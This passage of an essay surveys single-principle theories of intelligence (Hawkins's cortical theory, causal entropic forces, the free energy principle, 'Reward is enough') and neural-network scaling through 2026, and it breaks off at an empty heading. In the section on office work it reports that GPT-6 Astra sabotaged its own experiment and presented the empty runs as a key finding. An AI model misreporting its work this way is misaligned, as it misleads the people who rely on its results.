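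Others doubt that the resemblance explains much. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction is compatible with Solomonoff's method but doesn't show that a model uses anything like it. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of π, so Solomonoff's method would learn to predict them, but they look random to any method that only counts which patterns are common. A model could predict ordinary text very well by finding statistical patterns and still miss such regularities. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is similarly sceptical about using the theory to explain why neural networks handle new examples so well. A preference for simplicity helps only with some kinds of data, and researchers still have to find out which.

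*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), inspired by the Hutter Prize for compressing text, is a more direct attempt to build from the theory. It uses a small neural network to approximate the best possible compression of a single ARC-AGI puzzle, and reads the answer off the result. Without training on any other puzzles, the network solved about 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. However, its designers had built knowledge about grids into its architecture, such as that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours usually doesn't change the rule, so compression alone doesn't account for the score.

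## Single principles drawn from the brain, physics and reward, 2004 to 2026

AIXI came from mathematics, and nobody could run it. Other researchers took a single principle from something that already works, such as the brain, the physics of heat, or the way animals learn from reward. Their announcements reached far more people than Hutter's, and most came with a working program.

### Hawkins's repeated circuit

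Jeff Hawkins became known for the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, before turning to neuroscience. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, he argued that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs the same algorithm everywhere. The algorithm stores sequences and uses them to predict what comes next. Hawkins took the idea of a uniform cortex from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who thought the cortex consisted of many copies of one small unit, the cortical column. On this view, one region processes sight and another sound only because they receive different signals.

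Experiments on young ferrets gave the idea some support. Neuroscientists at MIT redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use them to see. But regions of the cortex differ in their layers and numbers of cells, and neuroscientists still disagree about how much those differences matter.

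In 2005 Hawkins co-founded a company, Numenta, to turn the theory into software. Suppose its sequence-learning program has to learn A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. After B and C, it can predict the last letter only if it has kept track of the first one. It does this by giving each letter a column of several cells:

1. When B follows A, one cell in B's column switches on. When B follows X, a different cell in that column switches on.
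2. Each of these B cells connects to its own cell in C's column, so C also has a different active cell in each sequence.
3. One of the C cells has a learned connection to D and the other to Y, so the program predicts the right ending.

In 2016 Numenta's researchers compared this program with LSTMs and several other methods at forecasting the number of taxi passengers in New York two and a half hours ahead. It was about as accurate as the best LSTM, and it adapted quickly when they altered the pattern of demand partway through. Numenta's software also did well at spotting unusual events in streams of data, but on a benchmark the company had designed. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh of the University of California, Riverside, later found serious faults in the benchmark's labels. In the taxi data, five events were labelled as unusual, while others just as odd, such as Independence Day, were not.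 These tests show that the method is respectable for narrow prediction problems, but they fall far short of supporting the book's claim about intelligence.

By 2019 Hawkins had changed his account of what a column does. In the Thousand Brains Theory, each column learns complete three-dimensional models of objects as an eye or a finger moves over them, and stores every feature at a position in a coordinate system. The first program built on the theory is called Monty, after Mountcastle. It senses only a small patch of an object at a time. A patch of curved surface could belong to a mug, a bowl or a soup can, so Monty keeps all of them as candidates. It then moves its sensor, works out where that movement would have taken it on each candidate, and checks whether the new patch fits. If the mug and the can are the two best candidates, Monty calculates that they differ most at the handle and moves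 the sensor there.

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects that it had already explored at 14 rotations each.

| Condition | Objects identified | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
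| The same, with every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is the most impressive, because Monty had never encountered the objects in that colour and must have relied largely on their shape. Other conditions made the task easier, since each object appeared alone and the sensor could jump straight to any point Monty selected. In a separate test, looking where two candidates differ helped only slightly, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cutting the typical number of steps from 30 to 28.

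Leadholm and colleagues also report that Monty's quick, continual learning compares well with that of vision transformers, a kind of neural network for images. They trained the networks on one image of each object at each of the 14 rotations, without adding the usual distorted copies. This is a sensible way to compare learning from equal data, but it doesn't show how well the networks can do when trained normally.

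*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) calls Monty a simple first version and predicts that its principles will be the foundation for a new type of AI. The theory holds that people use the same kind of coordinate system for mathematics and society as for mugs, but recognising mugs doesn't test this. The main difficulty for Hawkins in 2026 is that language models, which nobody designed around cortical columns, can do mathematics and Monty can't. The brain's circuit may still be a better design for robots that must learn quickly from touch and movement, but it isn't necessary for broad ability.

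### Keeping the most futures open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a principle from physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more ways to be tangled than to be straight. Physicists call this an entropic force, since entropy measures how many arrangements are available. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist, and Cameron Freer, a mathematician, applied the idea to possible futures instead of present arrangements:

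F = T ∇S, where S = −k Σ P ln P

P is the probability of one path the system might follow over a fixed period, and the sum covers all such paths. S is large when many different paths are about equally likely. The force F pushes the system in the direction that increases S fastest, T sets the strength of the push, and k is a constant.

Suppose a walker on a row of five cells takes one step left or right each turn and can't step into a wall. The cells, in order, offer 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2 possible two-step paths. The rule favours cells with more paths, so it pushes the walker towards the middle.

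The two men simulated four tasks. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and kept it balanced. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows, a large disc knocked a small one into a narrow tube, which freed another disc stuck inside. In the fourth task, two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. Nobody had specified any of these goals. The two men suggested that the force might be the basis of a general, "and potentially universal", model of adaptive behaviour.

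The two men made the puzzles easier by choosing which objects would feel the force and by setting the masses and drag so that pulling together worked far better than pulling alone. More importantly, the program calculated the force by simulating futures with the exact physics of the puzzle, so it didn't have to learn how its world works, as an animal or a robot must.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the work in the New Yorker. They pointed out that an ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes instead of waiting to preserve its options, and that people who marry give up options on purpose. A defender could reply that eating keeps the ape alive and so opens more futures later, but that prediction depends on how far ahead the ape is assumed to look. A theorist who can set that time after seeing what the ape does can explain either choice.

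Marcus and Davis also complained that the physics was made up, since real particles don't behave like this. The science writer Philip Ball had at first defended the paper against them. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) still argues that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under an invented law, and that the paper itself makes modest claims. He was much more critical of a video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's new company, which advertised a powerful new kind of AI that could make money trading stocks. The video didn't explain how the system worked or show whether the money was real. Davis told Ball that physicists might like a short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, but that he and Marcus judged theories by what they could explain or compute and "care very little about parsimony".

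In *Comment*, the physicist Hilbert Kappen (2013) raised a more damaging objection, that the force in the simpler examples should be zero. Suppose the walker in the row of cells bounces off the walls, so that a step into a wall leaves it where it was. Every step then has two possible results, so there are four two-step paths from every cell. Since no cell offers more futures than another, nothing pushes the walker to the middle. Kappen proved the same for any system that moves in discrete time steps with equal random noise everywhere, and noted that the paper's examples used such noise and walls that objects bounce off. He allowed that hidden variables might save the results for the two animal puzzles, but not for the particle or the pole.

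The idea has survived mainly in related theories. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) used it to model how individuals in a group affect one another. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues developed a related but better-defined theory, the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. They applied it to a simulated four-legged robot, which learned without any reward to stand, walk, spin and sometimes jump, because falling over ended the run and prevented further variety. A comparison robot that earned a point for every moment it stayed up spent long periods hardly moving from the spot. The experiment demonstrates well that lively behaviour can arise without a set task, but the principle provides no way to give the robot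 a particular task.

### The free energy principle

Since the mid-2000s Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has argued that living things behave as if they minimise a single quantity, called variational free energy. To stay alive, an animal has to keep its body temperature and other conditions within narrow limits, so it must avoid sensations that would be very improbable for a healthy animal of its kind. Friston calls such sensations surprising. Calculating surprise exactly would mean considering every possible cause of a sensation. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise, so an animal that keeps free energy low also keeps surprise low.

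Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, write out free energy for an agent that can't see whether a patch contains food. It is the sum of two terms, one measuring how far the agent's new belief is from what it expected beforehand and the other how badly the new belief fits the observation.

Suppose the agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance of food. It notices a smell that occurs 80% of the time when there is food and 20% of the time when there isn't. The table gives the free energy of three beliefs it could adopt.

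| Belief that there is food | Cost of changing the belief | Misfit with the smell | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 0.237 | 0.874 |

The free energy is lowest at 80%, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability, gives the same answer. At that point the free energy equals the surprise, which is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, because the smell had a 50% chance of occurring.

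In active inference, the part of the theory that covers action, an agent needs a list of how probable each outcome ought to be. It prefers actions that lead to the probable outcomes or reduce its uncertainty. Critics asked why such an agent wouldn't walk into a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing could surprise it. Friston and his colleagues answered that animals expect food and company, so an empty room would soon become very surprising. That answers the objection, but it also makes the principle compatible with anything an animal might do. The theory can explain a rat leaving the room by saying it expected food, or staying by saying it expected safety, so the charge that the principle forbids no observation is correct.

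Friston largely accepts this. He compares the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics, which predicts nothing about a particular pendulum until somebody writes down the forces on it. He thinks scientists should test the particular models they derive from the principle. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists had accurate laws for the forces, and there is no comparable list of what a rat expects.

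Active inference models make definite predictions once their expectations are specified. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote put simulated agents on a five-by-five grid with uncertain food supplies in two opposite corners. The active inference agents, whose only preference was to avoid running out of energy, mostly stayed near one corner. Agents that followed the maximum occupancy principle travelled back and forth between the corners. An experiment on real animals could distinguish between these models, although a defender of active inference could always add a preference for travel.

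Sometimes the principle makes no difference to behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that in a fully predictable world, an agent of this kind behaves the same as one that gets one point for every moment it stays alive, provided both give less weight to later moments. Both groups include Rubén Moreno-Bote, one of the inventors of the rival principle, though that doesn't affect the proof.

### AXIOM as a test case

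*AXIOM* (2025) describes a more ambitious active inference agent, which learns simple video games from the screen. It has four parts, each of which adds new components when its existing ones can't explain what it sees:

- One part groups pixels into objects.
- Another sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
- Another learns a set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing.
- The last learns which motion follows when, for example, a ball gets close to a paddle, and whether that brings a reward.

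AXIOM updates its beliefs by minimising free energy. It then predicts the results of many sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest total of expected reward and expected information. Its developers compared it with two strong neural-network agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games they had made for the purpose. Each agent got only 10,000 steps per game. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games, including Hunt, where it scored 206 and the other two scored 4 and 6. It tied with the better of the two networks in two games and did worse than both in the other two, Cross and Drive, although according to the text of the paper it matched or beat them in every game. It was also much smaller, with at most 1.6 million adjustable numbers, against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

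This is good evidence that a program can learn simple games very quickly if it starts out looking for objects that move in simple ways. The developers' own ablations help to show whether it also supports the free energy principle.

| Game | AXIOM | Without the information term | Without merging similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 |
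| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 |

Active inference differs from ordinary reward-seeking mainly in its search for information, but removing that search raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Many of those differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but there is no evidence that the search helped overall. The developers explain that it drew the program towards informative situations in which it lost points. Merging similar cases mattered far more in games such as Gold and Hunt, because it lets the program generalize. After missing a few balls, for example, the program can conclude that missing the ball is bad anywhere along the bottom of the screen.

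The remaining link to the principle is how AXIOM updates its beliefs. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the same mathematics without accepting any theory of life or the brain. The developers supplied the assumptions about objects, which they list as a limitation, and they hope later versions will discover such assumptions automatically. They had not yet tested AXIOM on harder games, such as Atari games or Minecraft. Friston's proposal therefore has a working model, but most of the model's success comes from design decisions that the principle didn't determine.

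### "Reward is enough"

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all of DeepMind, published "Reward is enough". They hypothesised that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that gets as much food as possible over its life has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. They suggested that perception, memory and social intelligence could all arise in this way, without a separate goal for each. They presented no new experiment and offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

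This differs from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which is about goals rather than abilities and holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) distinguishes the two ideas and works out the conditions someone's goals must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude goals that can't be compared or traded against one another.

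A factory owner may want a robot to move as many boxes as it can, but never to accept any extra risk of injury to move more. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each box and loses a million for each injury. An extra injury risk of one in ten million lowers its expected score by only 0.1 points, so it will take that risk to move one more box. A larger penalty makes the acceptable risk smaller but doesn't eliminate it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes this kind of limitation its main objection to Silver and his colleagues. It argues that general agents should keep several objectives separate, and that an AGI that maximised a single number would be dangerous.

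Some goals also can't be expressed as a reward if the reward depends on too little information. Suppose two robots may both keep left in every corridor or both keep right, but must never mix the two. If each robot's reward depends only on its own corridor and its own move, it has to make left and right equally good in each corridor, so it can't penalise a mixture. *Reward is not enough* (2022) mentions a proof that rewards restricted in this way can't express every task. Making the reward also depend on what the other robot does would fix this example, but somebody has to notice the problem and decide what the reward should depend on.

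The biggest weakness of the 2021 hypothesis is that reward can be "enough" in a trivial sense. For any fixed behaviour, a person can write a reward that gives a point for each step of exactly that behaviour, but this doesn't explain how an agent could learn the behaviour in a reasonable time. *Reward is not enough* goes further, concluding that reward maximisation neither explains the observations nor helps as a framework, and that it has worked only in a limited class of applications. That was too harsh even in 2022, since AlphaGo Zero had already become superhuman at Go by learning from a reward for winning.

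Sutton's later work has been more specific about the missing parts, and it treats reward as only one part of a larger architecture. In 2022 he and two colleagues published the Alberta Plan, a list of twelve steps towards an agent that learns continually from ordinary experience. He followed it with OaK, a design in which an agent invents its own smaller problems, learns ways to solve them, and plans with what it has learned. He says OaK depends on methods nobody has yet made reliable, including neural networks that can keep learning for a whole lifetime.

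In 2025 Silver and Sutton argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions, because human data will run short. Since choosing a reward is difficult, they proposed letting it change. If somebody asks to get fitter, a second network could combine measurements such as heart rate and sleep into a reward, and adjust the combination when the person complains. The agent would still maximise one number at a time, but much of the intelligence would lie in choosing that number.

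Their best example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and together they reached silver-medal standard. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by trial and error, with a proof checker supplying the reward. Reward clearly contributed a great deal to AlphaProof, as it now does to training language models, but AlphaProof began with a model trained on human writing, so it doesn't show that reward alone is enough. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

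### Wolff's theory of compression

Since 1987, Gerard Wolff, who works independently in Wales, has been developing a theory that computing and thinking both consist of compressing information. His program looks for patterns that match and merges them. For example, if a 20-letter phrase occurs ten times in a text, storing it once and putting a one-letter code in each of the ten places reduces 200 letters to about 30. *Unifying Computing and Cognition* applies a richer version, which lines up many partly matching patterns at once, to parsing sentences, medical diagnosis, planning and mathematics. In *The SP Theory of Intelligence*, Wolff (2015) suggests that the method could become as important for the study of intelligence as the double helix was for biology. He also says that his system has won no competitions, that no company has adopted it, and that it can't yet rival programs built for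 one job. His examples are unusually wide-ranging, but he chose them himself, and many small demonstrations are much weaker evidence than one good result on a problem set by an outsider.

### What a builder could use

These principles differ in how much of a machine's design they specify. Two teams working independently from the Thousand Brains Theory would build recognisably similar machines, with many copies of a unit that stores features at positions and compares its results with those of neighbouring units. If the teams worked from "Reward is enough" instead, their machines might have nothing in common except a number to maximise. The table lists what each principle supplied and what people had to add.

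| Principle | What it gives a builder | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| One cortical circuit | A unit to copy and a way to connect the copies | The features to sense and some rules for moving |
| Keeping futures open | A rule for choosing actions | An exact simulator and a choice of how far to look ahead |
| Minimising free energy | A rule for beliefs and a score for plans | The structure of the model and the preferred outcomes |
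| Maximising reward | A score for behaviour | The reward, the environment and the learning algorithm |
| Compression | A way to compare descriptions | The method of finding matches |

Only Hawkins's theory comes close to specifying an architecture. The free energy principle and the causal entropic force mainly describe what a successful agent does, and they become designs only once someone supplies a model of the world. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats active inference, maximum occupancy and a third theory, in which agents seek control over their surroundings, as versions of one principle with different constraints. If this is right, the constraints account for the differences in behaviour, and a builder needs to know how to choose them.

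Reward has led to far more capable machines than the most detailed plan did, even though it leaves nearly everything open, because a score lets builders try one design after another and keep whichever does best. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* credits Sutton's older reward hypothesis with starting the research that led to many of the field's most celebrated results. That credit is fair, because the hypothesis was a useful way to organise research, but people had to work out the methods behind those results separately, including tree search and the training of deep networks.

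## Scaling up neural networks, 2012 to 2026

Training large neural networks has gone further toward general intelligence than any other approach. In 2012 the best networks could label photographs, and by the end of 2026 they were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Many people credit this progress to the single idea of making networks that learn from data bigger and bigger, but that describes some of these years much better than others.

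### Training many layers

The perceptron rule couldn't train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Backpropagation, which came into wide use in the 1980s, can, because it calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the final error.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a first weight of 0.5 and then by a second weight of 2. For an input of 1 it outputs 1, but the correct output is 2. Adding 0.01 to the first weight would raise the output by 0.02, while adding 0.01 to the second would raise it by only 0.005. Backpropagation therefore changes the first weight four times as much. If it adds 0.2 to the first and 0.05 to the second, the output rises to 0.7 × 2.05, or about 1.44. Repeating the step brings the output to 2. The same method trains large networks with billions of weights.

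In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an eight-layer neural network in the ImageNet contest, where programs had to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. The correct name was missing from their program's five best guesses for 15.3% of the held-out test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. In an ablation test, they also found that removing any one of the middle layers reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

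Depth only partly explained the result. The network had about 60 million weights, and training it took 1.2 million labelled photographs and two fast graphics cards. Its architecture, which applies the same small detector all over the image, dated from the 1980s.

### How a transformer works

Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation called "Attention Is All You Need". A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and, unlike an LSTM, updates all the lists at once, which suits graphics chips well.

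Take Winograd's sentence about dropping a bottle of Coke on the table, "and it broke". To update its representation of "it", the network does the following:

1. It calculates three new lists from each word's numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query for "it" with the key for every word, and gets a score for each. Suppose the scores are 2 for "bottle", 1 for "table" and 0 for "dropped", and ignore the other words.
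3. It turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The shares are 67%, 24% and 9%.
4. It mixes the three words' values in those proportions and adds the result to the numbers for "it", which now carry a good deal of information about the bottle.

The mixture for all the words together is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the calculation in step 3. Training sets the rules for producing good queries and keys, along with all the other weights, so nobody has to write them.

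The transformer translated English into German better than any earlier system after three and a half days of training on eight chips. The paper's title, "Attention Is All You Need", was an exaggeration. About two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer are in an ordinary network that processes each word separately after the attention step, and shortcuts carry each word's numbers past both the attention step and this network. Yihe Dong and colleagues showed in 2021 that attention without these additions quickly makes all the words' numbers nearly identical as layers are added.

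### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the usual measure of success with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 25% after the first three words, its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many words, and a lower loss is better.

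In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how this loss changes with the size of the model, the amount of text and the computation spent on training. It falls along a power law in each, as Weng (2026) describes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. A common form is

L = E + a × C⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is the computation, and a, b and E are constants found by measurement. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict every word that people write.

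Suppose a team has trained three small models, with invented results in the first three rows of the table.

| Computation | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | |
| 10 | 3.10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 2.78 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.52 (forecast) | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 2.32 (forecast) | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 2.16 (forecast) | 0.16 |

The second improvement is 0.8 times the first. Under a power law, that ratio stays the same for every further tenfold increase in computation, which gives the rest of the table. The fitted formula is L = 1.5 + 2 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁹⁷. The team can use it to estimate the loss of a model that needs a thousand times as much computation as any it has trained.

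The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third loss had been 2.80 instead of 2.78, the ratio would be 0.75 and the forecast in the last row would be 2.28. Real teams use many more runs. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the company accurately predicted the model's final loss soon after the training run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

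The law also depends on how people train the models. Kaplan's group had advised spending most of any extra computation on bigger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model, and fitted the formula L = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of words or word pieces in the text. They tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with about as much computation as the earlier Gopher.

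| Model | Weights | Training text | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The losses in the table are calculated from the formula. Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, scored higher on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. So for two years the leading labs had followed an empirical rule that was wrong about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, even though its loss forecasts had looked accurate.

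### What changed for the small demonstration

The General Problem Solver and SHRDLU each showed that a mechanism worked at one size. Whether it would keep working at a larger size was a matter of opinion, and Simon and Lighthill disagreed. Researchers measure the slope of a scaling law from a series of small training runs, and anyone can check the resulting forecast by training a model one step larger. Latch's inventors would have needed similar evidence, such as a steady fall in the failure rate with each tenfold increase in stored fragments, on grids of several sizes.

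The scaling law supplies a small part of what Michie admitted AI lacked, an equivalent of aerodynamics. It lets researchers predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones, much as engineers use wind-tunnel tests of a small wing to predict how a full-size one will perform. But it predicts only the loss, which few people care about for its own sake.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, shows the limitation. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. It got two-digit additions right every time, while a version with 13 billion weights was right only about half the time and smaller ones did much worse. The loss had fallen smoothly across all these sizes, so the curve did not show at what size the models would learn arithmetic.

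Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose a five-digit answer counts only if every digit is right, and the digits are independent. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 80% it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement on single digits looks like a leap on whole answers. This explains many leaps well, but they are still hard to forecast, because a forecaster has to know which small improvements a task depends on. OpenAI used smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems quite well. On another test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

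Late in 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models over four years. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), Yudkowsky responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Learning from people and from checked answers

A model that only predicts text will often continue a question with more questions, because many web pages do. In 2022 OpenAI reported a fix that relied on about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second network learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, this network predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers with high scores.

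People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. GPT-3 would have ranked higher if the two models had been judged by prediction loss. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it launched that November.

Developers next began rewarding models for correct answers instead of answers people liked. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On a hard American mathematics exam for school students, o1 averaged 74%, against 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training.

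The Chinese company DeepSeek published a more informative experiment four months later. It started with a model trained only to predict text and had the model attempt each problem many times. Training then made the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. DeepSeek gave the model no human examples of reasoning, only a reward for correct answers and for using the required format. The model's average score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began to recheck its own steps. Its reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added some human-selected examples before training the version it released as R1.

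Labs then extended the method to tools. A model writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, and earns a reward when the tests pass. Progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best on three of four measures. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

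### Where things stood in late 2026

METR's 27-hour time horizon for public models is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed the next month. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

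Ordinary office work has been harder to automate. Epoch AI, a research group of a few dozen people, gave models its own tasks and graded the results as it would grade its employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models in the October round met 65% of the requirements. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models tested a month later met the standard on any task. However, Epoch had already dropped chart-making from the test because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch now leaves part of that work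 to AI.

METR found a similar gap when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article suggests, plausibly, that this is because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check proofs and programs, but not the choice of a research question. If that is right, the current unevenness comes more from the training signal than from the size of the networks, and further scaling alone may close the gap only slowly.

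### The dispute over prediction loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came close to restating the single-principle claim. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure. Labs could agree on limits based on it and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

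He supported this with the losses of 13 models on a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The table uses the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss to the typical probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next, assuming the loss is a natural-log average per piece.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
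|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The level at which groundbreaking mathematics began | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The differences look small compared with the change in ability that came with them. Because they are averaged over a lot of code that any decent model predicts easily, a small overall gain can reflect a large gain in the few hard places.

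The loss had also started falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that it fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. With fixed methods, a scaling law predicts smaller gains from each successive tenfold increase in computation, so steady growth in computation cannot explain the acceleration. Either something else changed or the measurement is flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected a flaw in the measurement. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admitted its held-out sample was small.

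Jared Kaplan, who had led the original work on scaling laws and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

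| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three rows are close to an ablation, because prediction stayed almost equally good while the index rose by 22 points. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also worried that such a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

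*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much of models' progress is not explained by lower loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and fitted their scores on Epoch's capability index to the underlying predictor's loss and the release date. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (35% to 75%, allowing for uncertainty) came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that this carries over to the leading closed models. He also points out that a lab could easily game the measure, since a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss and may be as capable as any other.

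Kaplan has the stronger argument about the yardstick, but his figures don't bear on Pachocki's other claim, that later training draws on what the predictor has learned. DeepSeek's experiment supports that claim because it started with a model already trained on a large part of the internet.

### Was it one idea?

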